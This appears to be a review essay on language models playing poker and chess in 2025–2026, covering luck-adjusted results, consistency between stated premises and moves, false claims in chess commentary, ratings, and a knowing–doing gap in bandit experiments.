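Singla and colleagues ran 50 sessions of 20 hands each in Poker Arena. Claude Opus 4.6 won an average of $315 per session, with a standard deviation of $715. The standard error of that average is about $101, so its lead is unlikely to be pure luck. Kimi K2 was just as clearly the weakest player, with losses equal to four fifths of Claude's winnings. The researchers found that the four models in the middle of the ranking were statistically tied.

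Provost and colleagues could correct their results for luck because they knew how GTO Wizard AI chooses its actions. The correction can reverse a ranking. Before it, Claude Opus 4.6 won 20.9 big blinds per hundred hands and GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting lost 26.3. After it, Claude lost 20.4 and GPT-5.3 lost 16.0, the best corrected result of any language model they tested. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) notes that the same method showed Pluribus, a program built for games with several players, to be superhuman in an experiment where it lost chips overall.

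Nobody knows the players' strategies in this way at a table of language models, so the traces are particularly useful there. Readers can check whether a model misread its cards regardless of who won the pot. The traces from the 3,799 hands contain thousands of statements to check against the cards, while the results add up to a single noisy total. However, a trace can't show how much a mistake cost, or even that it affected the move.

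Getting the facts right is also not enough to win. Poker Arena scores factual accuracy by searching each trace for claims about the hand, the pot odds and possible improvements to the hand, and checking them against the true values. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 0.74 out of 1, but lost $2,095 overall. It was the most cautious player, voluntarily entering only 14.8% of pots.

### How well the models of 2026 play

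The best measure of absolute skill is the luck-adjusted result against GTO Wizard AI, the near-equilibrium program used by Provost and colleagues. GPT-4 lost 136.2 big blinds per hundred hands, about twice the 64.6 it would have lost by folding every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 16. *PokerSkill* gives results from May 2026 for two newer models playing without special help, with GPT-5.5 losing 13.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 losing 17.0. Developers have since released stronger models, which probably lose less if the trend has continued, but a player who loses 13 big blinds per hundred hands is still much weaker than the program.

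A language model can do well against other language models and still play poorly. Grok 4 finished second in Poker Arena and had the highest average skill score of the seven models, but it lost about 60 big blinds per hundred hands against GTO Wizard AI, hardly better than folding every hand. The formats differ, since Poker Arena seats seven players and GTO Wizard AI plays one opponent at a time. GPT-5.2 had the highest rating in Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, but that may not indicate good play either, because the benchmark's 17 models played their 20,000 hands against each other.

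Sattiraju's *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players* instead compares seven models' individual decisions with a solver's, using 11,000 solved situations. GPT-5 mini chose the same type of action as the solver 59.9% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 59.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was limited to 2,000 tokens, 49.1%. A solver often mixes several actions in the same situation, so some of these disagreements are not mistakes.

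Models now misread cards less often, but they still do it. GPT-4 once described shared cards that included three fives as "five-of-a-kind". GPT-5.3 gets its own cards wrong in about 2% of hands, mostly by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit, or the reverse. Recent models still make larger errors too. *PokerSkill* quotes Claude Opus 4.6 describing its hand as a king and a queen, "complete air with no pair", when it held a four and a seven. Those cards gave it three fours, and a full house once the last shared card is counted.

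Provost and colleagues think misreadings explain some of the models' losses but not all. A rough calculation suggests they explain only a small share of GPT-5.3's. If 2 misread hands in every hundred caused its whole loss of 16 big blinds, each would have to cost 8 big blinds on average. Mistaking the suits before the flop should usually cost far less, because two cards of the same suit have only a few percentage points more equity than the same ranks in different suits.

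Most of the loss therefore probably comes from strategy. When an opponent raises before the flop, GPT-5.3 reraises only with its best hands and calls with almost everything else. An observant opponent can recognise that a reraise signals a strong hand and fold. Each reraise might still look well argued in its own reasoning trace.

This weakness might shrink as models reason for longer. In *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, the blogger weyxie tested three Claude models on toy games, and all three played poorly without reasoning. With reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 reached or came close to equilibrium play, even as the games grew more complicated, while Haiku 4.5 still did badly. weyxie concludes that no part of poker will remain too hard for larger models with more compute. That may be right, but a model can work through a toy game in its reasoning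 trace, and two-player no-limit hold'em has too many possible positions for that, more than 10^164.

Poker may also become less of a surprise test. Silver liked it as a test partly because he suspected the big AI companies weren't paying it much attention. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced that Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle were adding two-player no-limit hold'em to their public benchmark. This gives developers more reason to train for it.

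## Conclusions that contradict the model's own premises

When playing poker, a model can read its cards correctly, write down reasonable numbers and still announce a move that those numbers rule out. In Wang's study, the models almost always submitted the move they had announced. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2025, contradicted its own premises in at least a tenth of its decisions, nearly always by playing more cautiously than its stated rule required.

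### Four labelled lines

Wang's simulator seats four copies of one model at a Texas hold'em table. Each copy starts every hand with 10,000 chips, or 1,000 big blinds, so earlier losses can't affect later decisions. To test conclusions against premises, Wang made every copy write four labelled lines before its move:

- EQUITY: its estimate of its equity, from 0 to 1.
- POT_ODDS: its figure for the pot odds.
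- RULE: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.
- DECISION: fold, check, call or raise.

The prompt supplied the wording of the rule, so the model only had to copy it. The machine-readable record containing the action came after the four lines. A program can therefore check the decision against the model's own numbers and the action against the decision.

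In the logged hand described earlier, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise at any equity above 0.217 (the pot odds plus 0.05), but Haiku's DECISION line was "call", because of the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents". It then submitted a call, which matched its stated conclusion even though that conclusion did not follow from its premises.

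### Announced moves and submitted moves

Haiku's action differed from its DECISION line in 0.7% of cases, compared with 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025.

Wang got much higher figures with a program that searches the model's prose reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and treats the last match as the conclusion. By this method, the action contradicted the conclusion in 26.4% of Haiku's decisions and 22.0% of Flash-Lite's. (DeepSeek returns its reasoning in a separate field, so the program had almost no text to search.) The last match may not be the model's actual conclusion, however. If a model writes, "I should raise. Against a tighter player it would be best to call," and then raises, the program records a contradiction because the last match is "best to call". The program also found no conclusion in about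 half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Flash-Lite's.

Wang concludes that the higher figures mostly reflect how the program extracts conclusions. That is probably right, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the confidence intervals imply that Haiku's 26.4% comes from about 200 decisions and its 0.7% from about 1,900, so the two figures probably describe different runs with different instructions. Flash-Lite's drop from 22.0% to 1.8% is better evidence because both figures seem to come from the same run. Second, a model could argue for a raise, write "DECISION: call" and then call. The phrase search would correctly detect the conflict between the argument and the action, but comparing the DECISION line with the action would miss it. Some of the 22–26% may therefore be real contradictions that occurred before the DECISION line, and Wang does not report checking the mismatches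 by hand.

Other measurements of reasoning traces are just as sensitive to method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examined whether 10,276 reasoning traces acknowledged a planted hint. In each trace, one of twelve open-weight models had switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of traces. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language-model judges reviewed the traces that the search had missed. It was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer or only mentioned it in passing. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models by the search and panel combined, and seventh by Sonnet's judgements.

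Language models therefore nearly always carry out a decision they have stated explicitly just before acting, so the claim that they fail to do what they say needs revising. Studies that report a knowing–doing gap can miss this because they measure the step from reasoning to decision together with the step from decision to action, as the judge in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* does. However, Wang's test of the second step is easy, since the model only has to repeat a word it has just written.

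### Where the wrong decisions came from

Haiku made 2,032 decisions over 150 hands with the labelled lines, and 1,928 of its responses followed the format well enough to analyse. Its decision matched the reference action in 62.1% of these. Wang then sorted the errors in which all four lines were readable. An error counts as a bad input if the stated equity is more than 0.15 away from the simulator's estimate. It counts as a misapplied rule if the inputs are plausible and Haiku states the rule correctly, but its decision contradicts them. It counts as borderline if the numbers are close to a threshold.

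| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Errors sorted | 653 | 466 |
| Bad inputs | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Misapplied rules | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline cases | 28.8% | 40.1% |
| Misapplied rules as a share of all analysed decisions | 11.3% | 3.1% |

Haiku misapplied the rule 11.3% of the time and submitted a move it had not announced 0.7% of the time. For DeepSeek, the rates were 3.1% and 1.4%. The view that models go wrong mainly between premises and conclusion therefore fits Haiku much better than DeepSeek.

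DeepSeek's figures leave out the 38% of its responses that lacked a readable label, often because the model ended its turn too soon. Leaving them out is unlikely to explain the difference between the models. DeepSeek would have had to misapply the rule in about a quarter of the excluded responses, compared with 3.1% of the readable ones, for its overall rate to reach Haiku's 11.3%.

Wang describes these results as checks of internal consistency that do not depend on the reference action being correct. That is true of each individual contradiction, since anyone can see that 0.42 is more than 0.217, but the percentages do depend on the reference. Wang looked for misapplied rules only among decisions that disagreed with it, so the true rate of contradiction could be higher than 11.3%. For example, if Haiku overestimated its equity and then called where its own numbers required a raise, the call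 might happen to match the reference and not be counted. A contradiction that followed a badly wrong equity estimate would also be left out, because it would be classified as a bad input.

### Errors in the cautious direction

Haiku erred on the side of caution in 217 of its 218 misapplications (99.5%), calling, checking or folding when its rule required a raise. The stated equity exceeded the raising threshold by 0.19 on average, and by more than 0.10 in 72% of cases. Wang argues that a model unable to compare the numbers would err in both directions about equally, and that phrases such as "a weak hand" instead override Haiku's rule.

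The rule itself would produce some of this asymmetry. No action is bolder than raising, so every departure from a required raise is cautious. If the rule required a raise in 80% of decisions, even random slips would be cautious at least 80% of the time. Wang does not report the actual share, but it may well be high. When there is no bet to call, the pot odds are zero, and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05. An average hand against three opponents has an equity of 0.25, yet good players often check such hands. Some of the 218 misapplications may be ordinary checks like these. Still, random slips alone would produce 99.5% only if the rule almost always required a raise.

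DeepSeek also leaned towards caution, but mostly through its equity estimates. Estimates that were off by more than 0.15 were too low about four times in five. A low estimate can lead to a fold or a call without any contradiction, so checking the model's logic would not detect this kind of caution.

Wang tested the explanation for Haiku by changing the instructions. Two seats kept the original prompt, while Wang told two others to apply the rule mechanically, add no caveats about hand quality, and raise whenever the numbers required it, even with a weak-looking hand. Over 150 hands, misapplied rules fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% were still cautious.

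Haiku can evidently make the comparison in many of the cases where it had been ignoring the result, so not all of its failures are arithmetic errors. But the new prompt both banned hedging and instructed the model to raise, so it is hard to tell which change helped. Testing a rule that usually required folding would separate the two, because the ban on hedging should then reduce errors without any push towards bold play.

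Another of Wang's results, which Wang takes as a sign that knowing a rule is not enough, is weaker than it looks. In the main experiment, each seat had a different prompt, and one prompt included a rule based on pot odds. Models with that prompt did not reliably match the reference more often than the others. Haiku matched it 54.6% of the time, against 61.0% when told to reason step by step, and Flash-Lite matched it 49.3% of the time, its lowest score with any prompt. But the rule told the model to "call or raise" whenever equity was above the pot odds, while the reference required a raise once the difference reached 0.05. A model could therefore follow its instructions by calling and still be marked wrong. The prompt also didn't allow models to write out their reasoning.

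### Whether caution cost any chips

A decision that contradicts the model's premises is not necessarily worse, because Wang's rule is a crude poker strategy. It uses pot odds to choose between calling and raising, whereas *Basic Strategy*, a set of slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare poker course, uses them to decide whether to call.

When opponents will not fold, a more useful way to choose between a call and a raise is to compare the player's chance of winning with their share of the new bets. *Raising Draws for Value*, by Matthew Hilger in Card Player, advises players to put more money in when the chance of winning is higher. With an equity of 0.42 against one opponent, each extra chip that both players put in loses 1 − 0.42 × 2 = 0.16 chips on average, so a call is better than a raise. With the same equity against two opponents who both pay, each extra chip gains 0.42 × 3 − 1 = 0.26 chips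 on average. Haiku's appeal to "multiple opponents" therefore seems to support the opposite conclusion, because 0.42 is a strong equity against several players, and a raise that they all called would probably be profitable.

The answer changes again if opponents might fold. In the earlier example, the pot is 50 chips, a call costs 10 and calling gains 15.2 on average. Against one opponent, raising by 30 more gains 50 if the opponent folds, and 0.42 × 120 − 40 = 10.4 if the opponent calls. Ignoring later betting, the raise is better if the opponent folds more than about 12% of the time. But opponents usually fold their worst hands, so the model's equity would be lower against one who calls. If it fell to 0.30, the opponent would have to fold about 36% of the time. None of the four labelled lines shows how often the opponent would fold or what the model's equity would be after a call, so we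 can't tell from the log whether Haiku's call was a mistake.

Bolder play isn't automatically better either. Provost and colleagues tested two simple programs against GTO Wizard AI. One that always checked or called lost 241.1 big blinds per hundred hands, and one that always bet all its chips lost 380.6. Neither plays much like Haiku, but the results show that both passive and aggressive habits can lead to heavy losses. The mechanical instruction made Haiku follow Wang's rule more closely, but Wang did not test whether Haiku also won more chips.

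### Other ways of eliciting the premises

The labelled lines may have changed how the models played. They put both numbers and the rule directly before the decision, which could make a model more consistent than it would be in free prose. They also leave no place for objections to the rule, so a model that evaluates a raise as a bad move must still copy out the rule, and can depart from it only by making a decision that contradicts it.

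In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) asked models for their premises and their decisions separately. Three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters played five small games, including two simplified forms of poker. At every turn, the researchers asked for a move. They then asked how likely each of the opponent's possible hidden states was, in a separate query that repeated the situation without revealing the move. From these answers, they calculated which moves would be best if the stated probabilities were correct.

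The models chose one of those moves 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random choice. In many settings a model made the same move whatever the situation, so any agreement there was a coincidence. Where moves varied with the situation, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen2.5-14B, 17 points above for Mistral Nemo and 4 points below for OLMo 2 13B. These results are far less consistent than any in Wang's study. However, the models were told to assume an unexploitable opponent when asked for probabilities but not when asked for a move, so the two answers may rest on different assumptions.

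Language models are not generally cautious either. Wang's misapplication results cover only Haiku and DeepSeek in one game, and models in an experiment outside poker were too bold. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026; a different Wang) gave ten models hard questions and asked them to report their confidence. A right answer scored 1 point, abstaining scored 0, and a wrong answer incurred a stated penalty. If the penalty is 10 points, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is at least 10/11, or about 91%. At 76% confidence, an answer loses 0.24 × 10 − 0.76 = 1.64 points on average.

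The models answered almost everything anyway. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, their choices to answer or abstain matched their stated confidence between 12% and 62% of the time when the penalty was 10 or more. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode was the least consistent, and its average stated confidence was 76%. The prompt gave the scoring rule but not the 91% threshold, so each model had to work out when to abstain. A separate instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. That instruction also omitted the threshold, whereas the prompt that halved Haiku's misapplications specified exactly when to raise.

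## Chess: sound-looking plans for a position that is not on the board

A few words can describe a poker hand, but a chess position can contain up to 32 pieces, and a player has to know where each one would stand after every imagined exchange. Many language models from 2024 and 2025 lost track of the board and tried illegal moves. The best models of late 2026 nearly always play legally and are rated higher than programs that imitate good amateurs, but models released only a few months earlier still made false claims about the board in fluent commentary.

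### One exchange in a common opening

State tracking means keeping an exact record of a situation as it changes. An ordinary chess program stores the board and the rules explicitly, which practically guarantees a consistent record. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) notes that a language model has no such guarantee, so researchers must test whether it tracks the pieces correctly before they can assess its strategy. Chess suits this test because, as *Chess-World-Model* (2026) explains, a sequence of moves determines the position exactly.

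Chess notation gives each square a letter for its column (a to h) and a number for its row (1 to 8, counting from White's side). In one common opening, White has a bishop on b5, a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4. Black's knight on c6 protects a pawn on e5. White's bishop takes the knight, and Black's pawn on d7 takes the bishop. Should White's knight now take the pawn on e5?

A fluent but wrong answer might be: "No, the knight on c6 defends the pawn. White should castle, which keeps the king safe and continues development." The advice about king safety would suit thousands of positions. The remark about the knight was true a move earlier, but that knight is now off the board and nothing protects the pawn. Strong players usually castle here, so the answer recommends the right move despite its unsound reasoning.

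The real reason not to take the pawn is that Black's pawn has moved from d7 to c6, opening the d-file for the queen on d8. If White's knight takes on e5, the queen can go to d4 and attack both the knight and the pawn on e4. White moves the knight to safety, and Black wins the pawn back by taking on e4. A model that accounted for the missing knight but still placed a pawn on d7 would overlook this reply and conclude that White wins a pawn.

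Experimenters often supply the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of text in which letters stand for pieces (lower case for Black) and digits for runs of empty squares. Before the exchange, the sixth row is written p1n5, for a black pawn, an empty square, a black knight and five empty squares. Afterwards it is p1p5. The model receives FEN only for the actual position, so it must work out every imagined position itself.

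Even a low error rate adds up quickly. If a model updates the board correctly after 98% of imagined half-moves (moves by one player), and errors are independent, it has an 89% chance (0.98⁶) of tracking a line of six half-moves accurately. The chance that it tracks ten such lines without an error is only about 30%.

### False claims in fluent commentary

Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, gave six models a position and a move and asked them to explain the move to a club player. A language model divided each explanation into small claims and checked them with chess tools, which can report the piece on a square or the squares a piece attacks.

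In one example, the commentary praises a queen move to e4 because it centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to invade along the e-file. These are standard advantages of a central queen, but only the first is real in this position. The queen does not attack b4, so another piece must stand between the two squares, and a pawn on e5 blocks the e-file.

Without tools of their own, the models made false claims at these rates:

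| Model | False claims |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% |

The two Qwen models ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made them look worse. The rates are also estimates, and the true rates could be higher. Four experienced players agreed with 83% to 94% of the checker's rejections, but they also found errors in many of the claims it had accepted.

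The models also rarely criticised moves. Of 265 moves that were clearly good or clearly bad, 41 were bad, and GPT-5.4's F1 score for detecting them was 12.5%. A commentator who praised every move would be right 84.5% of the time but have an F1 score of zero, so commentary that misses bad moves could seem reliable to a reader who sees mostly good ones.

An earlier language-model judge, GCC-Eval, also failed to detect the false claims, despite having access to engine analysis. It gave high marks for relevance to 96.9% of GPT-5.4's commentaries, and to the same percentage of those in which at least half the checkable claims were false. Hebbar and colleagues found that GCC-Eval's scores distinguished between models, largely by their fluency, but not between a model's correct and incorrect commentaries.

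### Games against a random player

Playing whole games tests whether a model can act on its knowledge of the board. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models against an opponent that played random legal moves. Before each move, a model could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, but it received no record of earlier moves. A model lost if it made three invalid attempts in a row or used ten turns of conversation without moving. Each model played 30 games as Black. In *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, Saplin notes that a person with reasonable chess skills would easily beat such an opponent.

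The researchers reported average results for 15 reasoning models and 29 others:

| Outcome | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost through invalid actions | 24.4% | 71.9% |

The last row includes failures to use the commands correctly as well as illegal moves, so it is not a rate of illegal moves alone. A model could misuse the commands even if it tracked the position correctly.

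GPT-4o's games are better evidence of poor choices. Against an opponent that played at random, the November 2024 version never lost through invalid actions, but it won only one game, lost two and drew 27. Its games lasted 195 half-moves on average, close to the limit of 200.

OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games at medium reasoning effort. At low effort, it also played against a chess engine at several strengths, and the researchers estimated its Elo rating at 758, slightly above the average player on Chess.com. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win.

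*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in over 800 games and found the same limits against stronger opponents. No model beat Maia-1100, a neural network that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

### Finding legal moves and choosing among them

A chess player has to find the legal moves and choose a good one. Giving a model a list of legal moves partly separates these skills. The model can then play legally by copying a move from the list, so any remaining weakness must come largely from its choices. If the list makes little difference, the model could probably find legal moves already.

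Kolasani and colleagues ran this comparison with two small reasoning models against the random player. The scores count a draw as half a win:

| Access to legal moves | Grok 3 Mini (low effort) | o4-mini (low effort) |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| List on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| List always supplied | 68.3% | 93.3% |

Grok 3 Mini seems to have needed the list of legal moves, while o4-mini did well without it. o4-mini scored lowest when it had to request the list, which suggests that handling an extra command was harder for it than finding legal moves. But with 30 games per setting, o4-mini's 13-point difference between the first two rows could easily be chance, though Grok's 25-point difference is less likely to be.

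A list of legal moves helps only with the current position, because it does not show which replies each move would allow. In the opening described earlier, White's knight can legally take the pawn on e5 both before and after the exchange. The exchange removes the black knight on c6, which would otherwise recapture. The move would appear on the list in both positions, so the model would still have to work out what happens next.

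Puzzle results can also give a misleading impression of how well a model plays. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), an earlier version of GPT-4o solved 50.1% of 1,000 puzzles and gave an illegal move in 12.7%. Claude 3 Opus gave an illegal move in 46.4%. Solving half the puzzles looks much better than winning one game in 30 against a random player, but a puzzle requires finding only one strong move, while a game requires sensible moves throughout. Memory may also help with puzzles, since *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* notes that training data contains many chess openings, annotated games and tactical positions.

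### How well current models play

Language models have become much better at making legal moves. The Spectator called the play at Kaggle Game Arena's first chess event, in August 2025, "woeful", although most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. According to Kelly, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash topped Kaggle's leaderboard in February 2026.

More recent models appear in chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an independent project that rates models through games against each other and against programs of known strength. chessbenchllm supplies the board and the earlier moves. After an illegal move, a model gets one retry, and a second illegal move loses the game. Its ratings use the scale of the chess site Lichess, so they aren't directly comparable with o3's 758. These are some of its results from late 2026:

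| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| Maia-1900 | 1816 | fixed | 262 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
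| Maia-1100 | 1628 | fixed | 537 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 1148 | 956–1339 | 30 | 99.7% |
| Random player | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | −53 | −141 to 35 | 211 | 83.5% |

The best models have therefore overtaken Maia-1100, which none of the models in *ChessArena* could beat. GPT-6 Astra's whole rating interval is above Maia-1900, a version that imitates stronger players. Several other ratings are based on few games, so the order at the top is uncertain. The project's developer expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at exploiting repeated weaknesses.

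Even a low rate of illegal moves adds up over a full game. If illegal attempts are independent, a model that plays legally 98.2% of the time will make 40 moves without an illegal attempt in only about 48% of games. At 99.8%, it will do so in 92%.

Illegal moves no longer explain most of the difference in strength between recent models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both played legally 99.7% of the time, but Gemini's rating is about 1,000 points higher. Gemini either evaluates positions better or tracks them better when it looks ahead.

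Strong play does not require written reasoning either. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model without reasoning training, has a higher rating than GPT-5.4 at high effort. It may simply have learned to continue game records well.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests single decisions in 100 new positions, so models cannot have memorised them. Epoch AI generates the positions from simulated games that start with six random moves by each side, then uses the engine Stockfish to find those with a single best move. The best model scored below 40% when the test appeared in December 2025, though the newest models probably score higher, given the progress in full games. Five experienced players scored between 40% and 75% on samples of 20 puzzles that were somewhat harder than the full set.

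Epoch AI released version 2 in October 2026 after an audit found that some Claude models often ran out of tokens before submitting a move. Version 1 had counted these failures as wrong answers, although they were not evidence of how well the models understood the board. Overall scores in version 2 are broadly similar.

Kelly takes the Gemini models' references to piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety as a sign of strategic reasoning. The models may well reason strategically, but their results are better evidence of it than their vocabulary, because models also use this kind of language when they discuss pieces that are not on the board.

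### Memory for the board or reasoning about it

Weaker models often fail because they get the locations of the pieces wrong, while stronger models fail more often when they have to look ahead or judge a position. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tests these skills separately with 3,500 questions. The easiest group covers the rules and the board, such as listing every legal move or giving the exact position after up to 15 half-moves. The other groups ask for common attacking patterns, the best move in a puzzle, an engine's evaluation of a position, or the right comment on a move.

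GPT-5 with reasoning scored 97% on questions about the rules and the board but 40% on evaluating positions, where guessing among the five options would score 20%. Finding the best move in a puzzle was the hardest group of tasks overall, with an average score of 17.4% across 23 runs of 15 models.

GPT-5's 97% accuracy means it made about 33 errors in 1,100 questions. Even if all of them were among the 100 questions with the longest sequences of moves, it would have given the exact final board in about two thirds of those. It can evidently track a board well when that is the whole task, but it may lose track when it also has to compare plans and choose a move.

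Wen and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's wrong answers came from misreading the board, such as putting a knight on the wrong square or inventing a piece. In others, it misapplied the rules or wrongly concluded that no answer existed. They also describe correct analysis followed by a wrong move, but in one of their examples GPT-5 overlooked the benefit of promoting a pawn to a piece other than a queen. That seems to be a gap in the analysis, not a failure to act on it. They do not report how often each kind of error occurred.

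Adding a list of every piece and its square to the prompts, which removes the need to decode the FEN, raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall score from 14.5% to 23.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. Up to 2.9 percentage points of each gain may be artificial, because 100 of the 3,500 questions ask for exactly this list. The rest of the gain suggests that misreading the board had caused some of both models' errors, but even with the list they got more than two thirds of the questions wrong.

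The commentary errors Hebbar and colleagues found fit the same pattern. Open-weight models' errors were mostly misplaced pieces, misidentified attackers and illegal moves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoided such errors in the current position, but their imagined lines stopped matching the board after several moves. When the models could use chess tools, most of the remaining errors were tactical, such as overlooking a defence. These look more like failures of reasoning, since the models could check the board at any time.

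In lookahead, memory and reasoning are only partly separable. A player who searches for the opponent's best reply must update the board to see which replies are possible, so losing track of a piece changes the search. In the opening example, the final answer alone would not show whether the model overlooked the queen's move to d4 because it mistakenly left a pawn on d7 or because it had the right board but never considered the queen.

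Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a system that connects a small language model to a neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Queen has an Elo rating of 2697. Without the network, the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The network is itself a strong player, rated 2987, so the improvement may come from its judgement as well as from a better view of the board.

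## Correct knowledge followed by the wrong action

In tasks simpler than chess, researchers can check what a model knows separately from what it does. Experiments have found a knowing–doing gap, in which a model states or computes the right choice and then makes a different one. The gap appeared in an ordinary language model from 2024 and in fast decision models from 2026, but some of the best-known percentages make it look larger than it is.

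### Buttons with unknown payouts

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, which the player doesn't know. The player has 50 presses to divide between the button with the best rewards so far and others that might be better.

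The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule does this by giving each button a value and pressing the one with the highest:

value = average reward so far + √(2 × ln(total presses) / presses of this button)

The second term is a bonus for buttons the player has rarely tried. Suppose that after ten presses, red has averaged a reward of 0.60 over eight presses and blue has averaged 0.40 over two. Red's value is 0.60 + 0.76 = 1.36 and blue's is 0.40 + 1.52 = 1.92. A greedy player, who looks only at the averages, presses red. A player following the rule presses blue, because two presses are weak evidence that blue is worse. If there were also a green button that had never been pressed, its bonus would be infinite (the formula divides by zero), so the player would press it first.

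The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write down the rule, compute every button's value and act on the results. It played 64 games of 50 presses each, or 3,200 presses in total. The researchers counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the right button the highest value, even if the values it computed were wrong.

One reproduced trace shows why that allowance matters. The model had pressed blue four times and green seven, and put their UCB values at 1.17 and 1.47. The correct values are about 1.59 and 1.62, so the model was still right to rank green above blue. It also wrote that the other buttons had infinite values because it had not tried them, but then concluded that "the button with the highest UCB value is green" and pressed green.

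The paper illustrates the knowing–doing gap with this example, but the model's action matches its stated conclusion. The model made its error earlier, when it concluded that 1.47 was the highest value after writing that others were infinite. It misapplied a rule, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in its poker calls. Schmied and colleagues do not report how often the model named the right button and then pressed another.

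### What the 58% and the 64% count

The paper says that the model chose greedily in 58% of moves in one place and 64% in another. Both figures come from the same results, which are shares of all 3,200 moves:

| | Right button | Greedy choice | Other button |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct reasoning** | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| **Incorrect reasoning** | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

The model reasoned correctly in 90.3% of all moves (the sum of the top row; the figure is 87% in the paper's text and 89% in its appendix). In 58.1% of all moves, it reasoned correctly and then chose greedily. So when its reasoning was correct, the model chose greedily 64% of the time, pressed the right button 24% and pressed another button 12%.

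This table uses "greedy" in an unusual sense, to mean the button with the highest UCB value among those already tried. If that button is also the right one, the move counts as right rather than greedy. In the example above, green is the right button, blue is the greedy choice, and red counts as "other" even though it has the best average. Once every button has been tried, the greedy choice and the right button are the same, so the 58.1% consists entirely of moves in which the model passed over a button it had never pressed.

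This makes the failure narrower than it sounds. A player who follows the rule soon tries every button once. A model that settles on two buttons and ignores the rest can make a greedy move at nearly every step until the game ends, and each one adds to the count. The 58.1% may therefore reflect one persistent habit more than hundreds of separate lapses.

Another experiment by the researchers supports this reading. When software first made the models press every button once, their results improved greatly, so they could evidently choose sensibly among buttons they had tried. But the habit persisted when the researchers used stronger wording, and even when they told Gemma2 27B that infinite values should always win. In Wang's poker study, by contrast, Haiku misapplied its rule half as often when told to apply it mechanically.

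In games with 20 buttons, Gemma2 27B ignored untried buttons but lost less reward over 50 presses than the UCB rule did, because the rule uses so many of its presses on exploration. The model still failed to follow its instructions, but a longer game would be needed to show that it chose badly.

The models were also greedy when the researchers had not asked for the UCB rule. With ten buttons, Gemma2 27B tried about 6.5 of them on average when it reasoned first and only about 2.5 when it did not, so chain of thought increased exploration, but not enough. When one button appeared repeatedly in its history, the much smaller Gemma2 2B chose that button 96% of the time, even if it gave low rewards, compared with 14% for the 27B model. Reinforcement learning later reduced both greediness and this repetition in the 2B model.

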